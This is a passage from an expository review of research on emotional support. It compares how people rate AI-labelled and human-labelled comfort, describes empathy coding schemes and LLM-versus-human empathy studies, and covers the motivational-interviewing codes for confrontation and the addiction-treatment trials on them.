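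The label mattered most for replies that emphasized shared feeling and care. Among the six replies to the disappointed employee, Reply B's "I'm so sorry" reports a feeling, and a reader may doubt that a program has one. Reply C's "No wonder it hurts" is mostly about the employee, so its truth doesn't depend on who sends it. An AI label might therefore weaken C less than B, though Rubin and colleagues did not test these messages.

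Learning that support came from an AI can lower people's rating of it even after the conversation is over. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, people who thought a human had supported them rated the quality of that support 7.12 on average. After they learned that it came from an AI, their average dropped to 6.61, which did not differ significantly from the ratings of a group who had known from the start. Some may have lowered their ratings because they were annoyed at being deceived. Stress still fell from 6.45 to 5.91 in the group who had known from the start, but the caution about drops in stress measured without a silent control applies here too.

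In one experiment, Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, varied both the wording of the replies and whether they were labelled as coming from an AI or a human, and measured the change in participants' feelings. They asked 1,208 employed Americans to describe something at work that had made them angry, and then to discuss it over at least five rounds of messages. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Half the participants knew their partner was an AI, while the others believed they were writing to "Emily Carter", an expert in emotion regulation who had a fabricated LinkedIn profile, made occasional typos and typed at a human speed. The model encouraged reappraisal in all four conditions and also validated the participant's emotions in two of them.

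| Label | Style of reply | Rated success in regulating anger (1 to 7) | Fall in anger (points on a 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Reappraisal only | 3.44 | 0.92 |
| AI | Reappraisal and validation | 3.82 | 1.18 |
| Human | Reappraisal only | 4.03 | 1.24 |
| Human | Reappraisal and validation | 4.30 | 1.49 |

Validation increased the fall in anger by about a quarter of a point, whether the replies were labelled as AI (0.26) or as supposedly human (0.25). The human label increased it slightly more, by 0.32 points without validation and 0.31 with it. The two effects seem to add up, so validation helped about as much when people knew they were writing to a machine. The human label had a larger effect on ratings of success (about half a point) than validation did (about a third of a point).

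Li and Shih describe validation as narrowing the gap between AI and human support. It does when a validating AI is compared with a human who doesn't validate, but when both validate, the gap in anger reduction is as wide as before. Chatbot designers can use validation to improve replies, but shouldn't expect it to remove the effect of users knowing that a program sent them.

These differences are small and uncertain. The conversations were live, so the text differed between the two labels even though the model and instructions were the same. Li and Shih also excluded 87 people who didn't believe Emily Carter was human, all from the human-labeled groups, which could have made the label's effect look larger than it is. The validating model was instructed to say that it shared the participant's emotions, with examples such as "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well", so its benefit may come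 from the acknowledgment, the professed sympathy or both. The study had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the overall drop in anger, from 5.31 to 4.10, would have happened anyway.

### Whether anybody seems to be there

People who are told that a sender is a chatbot can still respond to it as if it had thoughts and feelings, or refuse to. Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, studied this with 137 Koreans who discussed a stressful event with a scripted chatbot called Allen. Allen asked everyone a series of questions. One group got only the questions, another also got relationship advice, and a third also got expressions of understanding and encouragement.

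Participants rated Allen's messages as less effective when they combined questions with emotional support than when they contained only questions. To find out who gave the lower ratings, Lee and Hahn showed participants a cartoon in which Allen receives an unwanted gift and claims to like it. Some participants explained this by a mental state, such as not wanting to hurt the giver, and others by something like the algorithm. Those who gave no mental explanation rated questions alone at 4.6 out of 7 on average, and questions with emotional support at 3.2. Those who gave a mental explanation rated both at 4.5. Advice did not significantly lower the ratings in either group.

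So sympathy from a program may irritate people who see nobody behind it. A participant in another study, *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", while others found the same chatbot's tone kind or understanding. But Lee and Hahn did not manipulate whether people perceived a mind in Allen. They measured it after the conversation, so a pleasant exchange may have led people to credit Allen with a mind. Allen's support was also poor. It consisted largely of stock phrases such as "I would feel the same way as you", and Allen sometimes misread the participant's emotion. The result may therefore be due as much to clumsy sympathy as to its coming from a machine. Lee and Hahn also did not measure whether anyone's distress rose.

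Generic replies do more harm when users have reason to expect better. In *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*, Rheu, Dai and colleagues labeled a chatbot as an expert or a non-expert and varied whether its feedback was generic or responded to what the participant wrote. Responsive feedback improved evaluations and made people feel more validated under both labels. With generic feedback, the "expert" got worse evaluations than the "non-expert" and left people feeling less validated. This is an example of expectancy violation, where people judge a reply partly by how far it departs from what they expected. In the ListenerBot experiment, good reports improved evaluations of equally generic replies, which seems to contradict this result, but those reports never made students expect much, so the replies were less likely to disappoint them.

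Low expectations can even help a program. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) first confirmed that people expect AI to be much less capable of empathy than humans and much less inclined to judge. Someone who has just been humiliated might well prefer a supporter who won't think less of them.

In the first two experiments, 1,699 people imagined arriving late for work at a bookstore and listened to a supervisor speak to them rudely. They wrote about how it felt and then heard a recorded message of support, which was the same for everyone. Some believed it came from an AI, and others believed it came from a coworker or, in the second experiment, a hotline worker. Those who thought it came from an AI worried less about being judged and reported less anxiety, stress and negative emotion than the others. In the first experiment, anxiety averaged 3.19 on a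 five-point scale with the AI label and 3.73 with the coworker label.

The advantage largely disappeared when people received real support. In the third experiment, 448 people described an unpleasant encounter of their own and received one message from either GPT-3.5 Turbo or another participant. Those who heard from the AI again worried less about being judged (1.39 against 1.74 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in negative emotion, anxiety or stress. Raveendhran and Foulk stress an indirect effect, in which AI support is associated with less fear of judgment, which is in turn associated with less distress. They had not predicted an overall difference, because the quality of the replies varied. Fear of judgment was also low in both groups, so there was little of it to reduce.

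In the later experiments, participants said whether the supporter had been more or less empathic than they expected. When all participants used the same GPT-4o chatbot, those who knew it was an AI said it exceeded their expectations by more than those who thought it was a hotline worker. They did not necessarily find it more empathic, since a supporter can exceed a low expectation and still rank below one who only meets a high one. In one experiment they also rated the AI's support as more effective. In the last, which used real human supporters, ratings of effectiveness did not differ significantly.

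These results are hard to reconcile with those of Rubin and colleagues and of Li and Shih, who found that an AI label makes support less effective. Part of the reason may be who the AI was compared with. Li and Shih's participants thought the human was an expert in emotion regulation, whom they had little reason to fear, whereas a coworker who hears how the boss told you off may remember it. Another possible reason is that some participants didn't believe the human label. Li and Shih removed those who didn't, but Raveendhran and Foulk excluded nobody from the experiments with the disguised chatbot. Any participants who suspected that the "hotline worker" was a program may have rated it lower, as Rubin and colleagues' participants did when they suspected AI help.

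The evidence on what people tell a machine is just as mixed. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves when they believed the chatbot was a person. But Beattie (2023), in *Support in the context of human-machine communication*, found that people were more likely to seek emotional support from a chatbot than from a human partner, and to ask for it more directly, although they liked the chatbot less. Raveendhran and Foulk found no significant difference in how much negative emotion people expressed.

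The sender's identity could matter most when a reply is dismissive, and the theory allows for two opposite results. Beattie and High suggest that "it's only a job" might sound even colder from a machine, because the insult comes from an unnatural source of support. Or it might hurt less, because people blame a technical limitation, while a human ought to know better. Beattie's experiment crossed human and chatbot partners with high and low person-centered messages. Highly person-centered messages did better on every measure of support, but how much better depended on whether the partner was a human or a chatbot.

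## Replies that ignore or dismiss feelings

People may rate comfort from a program lower partly because they doubt that a program feels anything. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described chatbot empathy as programmed imitation, and one distinguished displaying empathy from having it. The distinction also applies to people, who can feel for someone without showing it in what they write. Researchers who want to judge human and machine replies by the same standard therefore look only at the words. By that standard, a reply fails at empathy when it shows no concern for the help-seeker's feelings, no understanding of them and no interest in hearing more.

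### Scoring empathy in text

In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) built a coding scheme on this principle. The makers of Muffin later used the scheme. Sharma and colleagues wanted to give feedback to untrained volunteers on peer-support sites, who can show empathy only through text. Coders score a reply from 0 (none) to 2 (strong) on each of three mechanisms, for a maximum of 6 points. The sample replies all answer someone who writes "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

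| Mechanism | What the supporter does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Shows an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings and experiences the person hasn't mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

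Replies that contain only advice or facts score 0 on all three, and so do abusive ones.

Sharma and colleagues had eight trained freelancers code 10,143 replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network, for empathy. The coders' agreement (kappa) averaged .69, somewhat better than the figure of about .60 that earlier researchers had reached with face-to-face therapy. Sharma's team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges, where the average reply scored only 1.09 out of 6. Help-seekers gave 45 percent more likes to strongly empathic replies than to replies without empathy. But replies with strong exploratory questions got 44 percent fewer likes and 47 percent more answers, so likes are evidently a poor measure of how good a question is.

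The researchers relied on therapy research that links expressed empathy to good outcomes. They did not ask help-seekers how much empathy they perceived, because doing so in such a sensitive setting carries ethical risks. A high score therefore means only that a reply contains certain kinds of language.

A coder who applied the scheme to the six replies to the disappointed employee might arrive at these scores:

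| Reply | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dismissal) | 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| B (sympathy and distraction) | 2 | 0–2 | 0 | 2–4 |
| C (names the hurt, invites more) | 0 | 2 | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| D (blame) | 0 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| E (action plan) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F (takes a side) | 0 | 0–2 | 0 | 0–2 |

The ranges reflect doubts about how to code these replies. "Cheer up" is close to "Everything will be fine", which counts as a weak emotional reaction. "That's awful" sounds like "This must be terrifying", but it describes the event rather than the writer's feelings. A coder who ignores the accusation in D could treat the reply as a version of "What happened?". The phrase "used you" in F names an experience the writer never mentioned, but a lenient coder might accept it as an interpretation.

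B can match or beat C on this code, although C is three or four levels higher on Burleson's scale. "I'm so sorry" earns full marks for an emotional reaction because it states what the supporter feels, even though it doesn't tell the writer that the hurt makes sense. C does tell the writer that, but it gets no points for emotional reactions because it is entirely about the writer.

The two scales also differ at the low end. Burleson distinguishes between condemning, challenging and ignoring a feeling, while Sharma and colleagues score all three at or near 0, along with a polite list of job-hunting tips. Their scale has no negative scores, so a supporter loses no points for rejecting a feeling. For example, "I'm so sorry, but it's only a job" would still earn 2 points.

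People can also raise their scores in questionable ways. In a small trial, three people rewrote replies after feedback based on the code, and their average score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. One original reply recommended "mindful meditation". The new version expressed sympathy, mentioned the supporter's own struggles and asked whether the person had considered meditation. Sharma and colleagues counted that question as an exploration, though it makes the same suggestion as the original reply.

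### Leaving feelings out, rejecting them and replacing them

Replies can score near 0 for quite different reasons. Reply E leaves out the writer's feelings, which may disappoint someone who wanted sympathy. Reply A instead disputes that the loss hurts, so it resembles the remarks on the minimizing subscale of the Unsupportive Social Interactions Inventory.

Supporters can also shift attention from the help-seeker's feelings to their own. None of the six replies does this, but an example would be "That happened to me once, and I was furious for months." Sharma and colleagues would score this reply as a strong interpretation, because describing a similar experience can show understanding, but other researchers count turning the conversation to oneself as a fault.

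A conversation from the Lend an Ear experiment, described below, shows how the fault develops. A language model played someone whose mother had just received a cancer diagnosis. The supporter answered, "my mom was diagnosed with cancer last year". Still in its role, the model said it was sorry and asked how the supporter had coped, so after one exchange the person who needed comfort was giving it. The supporter might have avoided this by mentioning the diagnosis and then asking about the other person's mother, but a code that records only whether a reply mentions a similar experience would score both replies the same.

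### The Lend an Ear experiment

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how often ordinary people make these mistakes. In the study, 968 American participants were asked to support a troubled conversation partner played by GPT-4o. Each had three text conversations of about four minutes, for a total of 2,904. The partner had lost a job, a promotion or a parent, felt undervalued at work, or had a mother with cancer.

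An LLM judge rated six of the supporter's behaviors in each conversation from 1 to 5. The overall score adds the ratings for three desired behaviors (encouraging the partner to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding) and subtracts the ratings for three undesired ones (giving unrequested advice, talking about oneself and dismissing emotions), so it runs from −12 to 12. Dismissal lowers this score, which it cannot do under Sharma and colleagues' coding scheme.

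In a separate analysis, the researchers used a program to group participants' sentences by theme and sorted the themes into categories. They classed 22 percent of messages as "misattuned", meaning the messages gave advice, dismissed emotions or shifted attention to the supporter. Advice made up most of this category. In conversations before any training, advice accounted for 19.2 percent of the themes, compared with 4.9 percent for dismissing emotions and 1.3 percent for self-oriented remarks. Outright dismissal seems fairly rare, at least among people who know their task is to be supportive.

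The 22 percent figure is also a high estimate of failures, because it includes remarks that many grieving people would welcome. The themes under "dismissing emotions" include telling people not to feel guilty and saying that something will take time, and those under advice include any mention of prayer.

Participants' empathy, as measured by two questionnaires, explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their scores. Participants were also poor judges of their own replies. 87 percent said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the LLM judge agreed in only 9 percent of cases. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel for someone but don't know how to express it.

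That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. The longer questionnaire mostly asks how easily people catch others' emotions, such as whether they feel pain in their own leg when a film character is injured. Someone could score low on this and still care a great deal. Their conversation partner was also a program playing a part, so no one in these conversations was distressed. The result still supports judging the text separately from the supporter, since kind people evidently don't always write replies that sound kind.

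After their first conversation, some participants watched two short videos by a communication expert, some received personal feedback from an AI coach, some got both, and a control group got neither. The videos raised overall scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26. The coach also reduced dismissal by 0.43 standard deviations and self-oriented replies by 0.22. But most people did not improve by more than the measurement error; 21.6 percent of those with the coach did, as did 26.3 percent of those with both and 2.9 percent of the control group.

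The study is partly circular because GPT-4o played the partner, coached the participants and scored the results, and the coach taught the same six behaviors that the judge counted. The researchers also wrote the partners' needs into the script. Sophia, who has missed a promotion, finds her friends' encouragement empty and needs someone to "acknowledge the sting of this setback", but a real person in her position might prefer advice.

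To check the scores, the researchers asked 150 other people which of two conversations would make someone feel more heard. These raters picked the higher-scoring conversation 51 percent of the time when the scores differed by 1 point, 73 percent at 5 points and 93 percent at 10. The scores match onlookers' views of good comfort only when the difference is fairly large.

### Language models against human supporters

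Onlookers usually find LLM replies more empathic than human ones. In an early comparison, *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) showed about 190 raters replies to 15 Reddit posts without saying who had written them. Replies by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral got higher empathy ratings than those by a research assistant trained in psychology. The comparison included only this one human writer, so the result may not hold for people in general.

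*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models' replies to 101 posts with replies by 27 writers who had degrees in psychology or a related field. On a five-point scale for empathy, the writers' replies averaged 3.71 and the models' between 4.14 and 4.20. This result is typical. All 19 comparisons combined in *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Desmond Ong and colleagues, favored AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65 percent of the time.

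The size of the gap between LLM and human replies depends heavily on who rates them. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, collected 3,652 replies to people who had received abusive messages such as "You're an idiot". When GPT-4o rated emotional validation on a seven-point scale, LLM replies averaged 5.92, laypeople's 2.60 and mental health professionals' 2.44. When 431 people read a sample of the replies, the averages were 5.25 for GPT-4o's replies, 4.38 for laypeople's and 4.07 for professionals'. The LLM lead over professionals shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.2. The readers also felt more heard by the LLM replies and more able to cope. But they were reacting to a written scenario, and the professionals were writing brief answers about strangers.

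In all three of these studies, readers judged written replies to a post or scenario they were given. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead had people discuss a recent emotional experience of their own for five minutes. Participants first said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other and told them which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human listener was another participant with the same instructions to be supportive.

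Among the 944 people in the analysis, those who had wanted an AI rated its empathy 0.72 points higher than that of the human listeners. Those who had wanted a human did not rate the AI significantly higher. Yet an LLM judge found no difference between the AI's replies to the two groups, so people experienced the same level of empathy in the text differently. A code for expressed empathy therefore can't predict such differences.

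In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), readers preferred AI-written relationship advice whatever the label said, although readers usually rate a reply lower when it is labelled as AI-written. But 31 percent of participants failed a recall check, so many may not have taken in the label.

The human replies in these comparisons came from a research assistant, paid writers, survey respondents and strangers in a chat, not from friends or relatives. The studies show that language models are good at writing empathic messages to strangers, which is hard for humans.

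### When nearly every chatbot passes

Kumar and colleagues also had four language models act as the supporter in 100 conversations each. All four had the highest possible median score for validating emotions and the lowest possible for dismissing emotions and for self-oriented replies. On the overall scale, which has a maximum of 12, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 11.58, Claude Sonnet 4.5 11.49 and GPT-5.1 11.27. The older GPT-4o averaged 8.57, partly because it gave more advice.

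Scores this close to the maximum can't rank the newer models. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 is 0.31 points, while each model's scores varied across conversations with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9. A developer could still use such a test to check that an update hasn't made a chatbot colder. But a benchmark that gives empathy a large share of the total will make chatbots look more alike than they are, because replies that acknowledge every feeling can still differ in other ways, such as whether they accuse the writer's manager of corruption.

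The test was also easy. The instructions told the models that the conversation was for practicing empathic communication, and the partner talked about little except feelings. Models tend to produce the tone they are asked for. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a reply with very little empathy, it wrote of a heartbroken colleague that "she'll get over it". In a harder test, the disappointed employee might ask for practical help, such as with a CV, and mention feeling stupid only in passing. Near-perfect scores in a comforting exercise don't show how often a chatbot would acknowledge such a feeling.

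### Formulaic empathy

A chatbot can validate feelings in much the same way every time. Gueorguieva and colleagues measured this similarity by labeling each phrase of a reply with one of ten tactics, including paraphrasing (P), validation (V), advice (A) and information (I). Each reply becomes a string of letters such as PVPAIA, and a search pattern can find replies that share a structure.

Most LLM replies followed one template. They paraphrased and validated what the person wrote, sometimes after expressing sympathy. They then gave advice and information tied to the person's situation, mixed with encouragement or more validation. The template matched 83 to 90 percent of the replies from three models and 40 percent of those from the psychology-trained writers. Because the researchers had developed it on these replies, they tested it again on newer models' replies to 1,000 other posts. It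 matched 60 to 83 percent of those replies, but only 6 percent of popular Reddit comments on the same posts.

Part of this uniformity may come from the setup, because every model received the same short prompt with a 150-word limit, while the human writers had no limit. But Kumar and colleagues found a similar tendency in live conversations. They measured how much each message differed in meaning from the most similar message by another supporter, on a scale where 0 means identical. The models averaged about 0.18 to 0.20, compared with about 0.44 for a random sample of human conversations.

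The human conversations with the best empathy scores were also less original than the rest, at 0.35 to 0.38. Good comforting is probably somewhat conventional, and a grieving person rarely needs an unusual condolence. Gueorguieva and colleagues suspect that people notice the pattern only after several conversations. Each rater saw a handful of replies to different people, so the study can't show whether a regular user would tire of it or feel worse.

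Coding replies for the presence or absence of empathy is a poor way to detect formulaic ones, because coders score one reply at a time and a formula only becomes visible across many. If a chatbot sent "No wonder it hurts, you put so much into this" to a thousand people, each copy could get the top score for interpretation. The scores would reveal a formula only if the formula consistently left something out. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first sample, for example, at most 11 percent of any model's replies contained a question, so most would score 0 for explorations.

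Sharma and colleagues' tests suggest that their classifier depends little on whether a reply fits the person. When they removed the help-seeker's post and trained the classifier on replies alone, its accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, so it could still assign the right empathy score in most cases. The post did matter in some cases, because a stricter measure, which gives rare scores the same weight as common ones, fell by up to 8 points.

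## Confrontation

Reply D ("What did you do to lose it?") and Reply E, a civil list of things to do, both score close to 0 on Sharma and colleagues' empathy code, which doesn't record that D blames the employee. Counseling researchers have a category that covers blame, called confrontation. They developed it to check whether counselors were practicing motivational interviewing (MI), a style best known from alcohol and drug treatment. An MI counselor draws out a person's own reasons for change and avoids argument.

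### What the manuals count as confrontation

The psychologist William Miller, one of the founders of MI, wrote an early manual for coding recorded sessions, *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)* (Miller, 2000). It lists twelve ways to confront a client: disagreeing directly, arguing, correcting, shaming, blaming, persuading, criticizing, judging, labeling, moralizing, ridiculing and questioning the client's honesty. Miller says these responses have a "negative-parent quality" because the therapist disapproves from a position of power. The question "What were you thinking?" also counts as confrontation because it is an accusation, and so does "You actually looked for a job this week" if the therapist says it sarcastically.

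The later *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, keeps most of this definition. Coders divide the session into complete thoughts and give each of the counselor's thoughts one of 17 codes. Five kinds of remark count as inconsistent with MI: confronting, warning, giving orders, advising without permission, and raising a concern without permission. In one example, a client can't believe that the authorities took away their driver's license. The reply "You knew you'd lose your license and you drove anyway" is coded as a Confront. Stating only that the client lost the license because of drunk driving is coded as a reflection, although the facts are the same.

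Houck and colleagues tell coders to use Confront only for unmistakable cases and to choose another code when in doubt. Yet some of their examples are very kind. When a client says "I'm an awful mother" and the counselor answers "No you're not, you're a great mother", they code the answer as Confront because the counselor disagrees. They also code "Sure you can!" as Confront when it is said to someone who feels unable to do something.

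A related manual, *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (the MITI; Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), treats such reassurance differently. In one example, a client calls herself a terrible mother, and the clinician contradicts her, acknowledges that she has some troubles and calls her a great mother. The MITI codes this as Affirm, which counts in the clinician's favor, because the clinician is clearly trying to support her. It includes warnings under Confront, whereas Houck and colleagues give them a separate code. The MITI has only two codes for replies that break the rules of MI, which it calls "MI non-adherent": Confront and Persuade. Persuade covers arguing to change the client's mind and giving advice that doesn't leave the client free to ignore it.

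Theresa Moyers worked on both manuals, so even experts with the same training and purpose can disagree about whether contradicting someone to reassure them is a fault. A program trained on coded examples will learn to judge such replies differently depending on which manual the coders used.

### From treatment method to forbidden behavior

Confrontation was once a respected treatment for addiction in the United States. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) traces its history. In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychiatrist Harry Tiebout argued that alcoholics had an immature character protected by defenses such as denial, and that therapists could speed up recovery by breaking down those defenses. In 1958, Charles Dederich, who had been sober for less than a year, founded Synanon, a community of former addicts in California. Its members played "the Game", a group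 session in which they attacked and ridiculed one another. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 American treatment programs were modeled on Synanon.

Hazelden, an influential treatment center, adopted a milder version called the "hot seat". A patient sat in the middle of the group while the others assessed them against a list of 23 items, 22 of which were character defects. In 1985, Hazelden publicly described confrontational counseling as a thing of the past.

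White and Miller think the method became more dangerous as it spread. At Synanon, everyone gave and received criticism, and people had chosen to join. In professional programs, only the clients were criticized, and courts had ordered some of them to attend. People who feel accused also tend to defend themselves, and a counselor who expected denial could easily mistake this for a symptom that proved confrontation was needed.

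MI's founders deliberately offered an alternative, and the Confront code is so broad partly because it covers much of what they wanted counselors to stop doing. Within MI, the code marks a departure from that method. When researchers apply it to conversations that aren't MI, as they later did for Muffin, it becomes a general label for a dysfunctional communication skill.

### Challenging feelings, conduct and interpretations

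The manuals count direct disagreement as confrontation, whatever the counselor disagrees with. But a supporter can challenge a person's feelings, conduct or interpretation of events, and these challenges probably have different effects.

Reply A ("It's only a job, cheer up") challenges a feeling, which is why it belongs near the bottom of Burleson's scale.

Reply D challenges the employee's conduct, as the manuals' examples usually do. It assumes that the employee did something to lose the promotion, although the message mentions only two years of work and a trainee who got the job. Most coders would probably mark it as Confront, like "What were you thinking?". But D is also an open question, and a typed message has no tone of voice to show whether the sender is curious or scornful. Coders who are unsure are supposed to avoid Confront. The alternative is Open Question, which Houck and colleagues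 count as consistent with MI, so one close decision could change D's classification from inconsistent with MI to consistent. A supporter who only wants to know what happened could ask "Did they tell you what decided it?", which doesn't assume any fault.

The employee's "I feel stupid for caring this much" expresses an interpretation as well as a feeling. If the supporter answers "You're not stupid", a MISC coder could mark this as Confront, by analogy with the awful mother example. Yet according to the theory of conversationally induced reappraisal, revising such interpretations is a source of relief. Batenburg and Das's results fit that idea, but their reappraisal reply never told the writers they were wrong. The experiment therefore supports offering a new interpretation more than contradicting the old one.

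Houck and colleagues have a separate code, Reframe, for offering a new interpretation. In one example, a client complains that her husband nags her about her medication, and the counselor replies, "Sounds like he's pretty concerned about you". They acknowledge that a reframe can come close to a Confront because it expresses disagreement indirectly, but a confronting counselor corrects the client in the tone of an expert. For the employee, a reframe might be "Caring this much shows how seriously you take your work."

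Even a tactful new interpretation can be unwelcome. *How Does Therapy Harm?*, a synthesis of research on clients' bad experiences, includes an interview study by Grafanaki and McLeod in which some clients found it empowering to arrive at a new story about their lives, while others found the new story threatening, painful or untimely. After ten minutes of conversation, the disappointed employee might welcome the remark about taking work seriously, but might find it glib as a first reply.

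### Three hard cases

Suppose the conversation with the employee continues, and the supporter has to deal with a contradiction, a false belief and a danger. The employee claims to have stopped caring about the job, then mentions lying awake over it all week. Later, the employee wrongly assumes that company rules forbid asking why someone else was chosen. Finally, after drinking a bottle of wine, the employee plans to drive to the manager's house. The table shows how a coder would probably apply MISC 2.5 to some possible replies.

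| Reply | Likely code | Consistent with MI? |
|---|---|---|
| "You say you've stopped caring, and you've been awake over it all week. How do those fit together?" | Open Question | Yes |
| "You obviously do care. Stop fooling yourself." | Confront, then Direct (an order) | No |
| "No, you're wrong about that." | Confront | No |
| "The company lets unsuccessful candidates ask for feedback." | Giving Information | Neither |
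| "If you drive now, you could kill someone." | Warn | No |
| "I'm worried about you driving after a bottle of wine." | Raise Concern without permission | No |

Coders do not count a gentle question about a contradiction as confrontation. They treat the statement before it as part of the question, because it only provides context. According to White and Miller, staff at treatment programs like Hazelden's began to ask questions of this kind in the 1980s and 1990s, to clarify discrepancies in what patients told them. Tone matters a great deal, however. In an example that both manuals code as Confront, a counselor points out that a client eats two portions of fruit a day, rather than the five the client reported, and adds that it is easy to deceive yourself.

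Whether a correction is confrontational also depends on its wording. "Corrects" is on the list of confrontational behaviors, but a supporter can often give the right information without saying that the other person is wrong. This works well for a company rule, but less well when the person has to abandon a belief immediately. If someone believes that doubling a dose of medicine is safe, for example, a neutral sentence about recommended doses may not be clear enough.

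The most serious problem concerns the warning. "Please don't drive" would count as an order and "You could take a taxi" as advice given without permission, so both also break the rules of MI. Saying "I'm worried" would break them too unless the supporter first asked permission to share the worry. The MITI has no more favorable category for a blunt warning, since Moyers and colleagues code even "Continuing to drink at these levels can really harm your liver" as Persuade. These rules don't imply that a counselor should let a drunk client drive away, because the manuals measure only whether the counselor is practicing MI. An emergency may be a good reason to stop practicing it for a minute.

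### What the trials found

In the best-known experiment on confrontation, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned problem drinkers to counseling in either a confrontational style or a client-centered one, in which the counselor listens and reflects what the client means. The same counselors used both styles, so neither group could have done better because it had better counselors. White and Miller report that drinking fell by 69 percent in the client-centered group and 41 percent in the confrontational group. The sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

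The researchers then listened to recordings of the sessions to check what the counselors had actually done. The more a counselor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. The correlation was .65, which is unusually strong for a link between a way of talking and later behavior.

The correlation is weaker evidence than the random comparison, though, because clients were randomly assigned to a counseling style but not to an amount of confrontation. Counselors may have argued most with clients who resisted change from the start and would have kept drinking anyway. An earlier experiment by Patterson and Forgatch makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. According to White and Miller, it showed that counselors could raise and lower a client's resistance within a single session by switching between confrontational and supportive styles. In the 1993 study, resistance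 during sessions also predicted less change afterwards.

White and Miller reviewed four decades of research and found no clinical trial that showed confrontational counseling to be effective against drug or alcohol problems. In a Norwegian trial with 46 patients, adding an intensive encounter group to ordinary treatment made no significant difference to drinking after six months. In another trial, four times as many people dropped out of a confrontational group as out of a behavioral one. Among 137 older patients at a veterans' hospital in Dallas, a program with empathic staff that aimed to build self-esteem had more than double the abstinence rate of a confrontational program after a year.

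Some results suggest that confrontation can do harm. In a Canadian trial with 100 offenders, confrontational group therapy did no better overall than routine treatment, but offenders with low self-esteem reoffended more if they received it. Another trial randomly assigned drunk drivers to hear from people whose lives a drunk driver had devastated. This made no difference to first offenders, but those with more than one earlier offense were more likely to offend again. In exit interviews, offenders reported feeling ashamed and humiliated. This result is relevant to comforting because the speakers made people feel terrible about themselves without insulting them.

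The review has weaknesses as evidence about individual replies. It combines shouting matches, lectures, family interventions and videos of drunk patients, and many of the trials compared whole treatment programs that differed in several ways. A lack of benefit also isn't evidence of harm, particularly when the alternative was another active treatment. And Miller had helped found a method whose main rival was confrontation, and had led one of the trials he reviewed. His conclusion about aggressive confrontation is still hard to dismiss, because the researchers in so many trials didn't find the benefits they expected.

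White and Miller also describe a 1980 study by Miller, Taylor and West, in which supervisors ranked nine counselors by their skill in accurate empathy before anyone knew how their clients would do. All nine delivered the same behavior therapy to randomly assigned problem drinkers. Six months later, all of the most empathic counselor's clients had improved, while 75 percent of the least empathic counselor's had not. However, 67 percent of the fifth-ranked counselor's clients had not improved, a higher rate than for the three counselors ranked just below. The percentages suggest that each counselor saw only a few clients.

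Valle found a similar pattern in a 1981 study. After six months, 20 percent of clients whose counselors had weak client-centered skills had relapsed, compared with 5 percent of those whose counselors were highly skilled. After two years, the figures were 38 and 18 percent. These differences are large, but they concern empathy and related skills. A counselor can fail to understand a client without ever confronting them, so the results are more direct evidence for listening than against disagreeing.

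### The case for challenging people

Some clinicians think the reaction against confrontation went too far. Polcin (2006), in *Reexamining confrontation and motivational interviewing*, argues that many MI practitioners overemphasized its client-centered side and neglected its equally important directive side. He redefines confrontation as bringing up the harm that clients may suffer from their substance use. By this definition, confrontation is an integral part of MI, and a counselor could practice it without arguing or trying to break down denial.

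White and Miller end up close to this position. They note that "confront" literally means to come face to face, and suggest treating this as a goal for the client instead of a style for the counselor. For example, a heavy drinker can face the facts by reading a letter that compares their drinking with other people's. White and Miller cite evidence that such letters can reduce drinking even without personal contact.

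Who does the confronting may also matter. *Relatives' Perspectives on What Works to Reduce Problematic Alcohol Use*, a study of older drinkers, describes the evidence on confrontation as mixed. When relatives are hostile or the relationship has little trust, the drinker may want to rebel. But people have also described confrontation from family and friends as supportive and helpful, especially those who used substances heavily or expected to struggle to stay sober. A sister who says "I'm frightened for you" shares a history with the drinker and will still be in their life next week, so a chatbot would have difficulty achieving the same effect.

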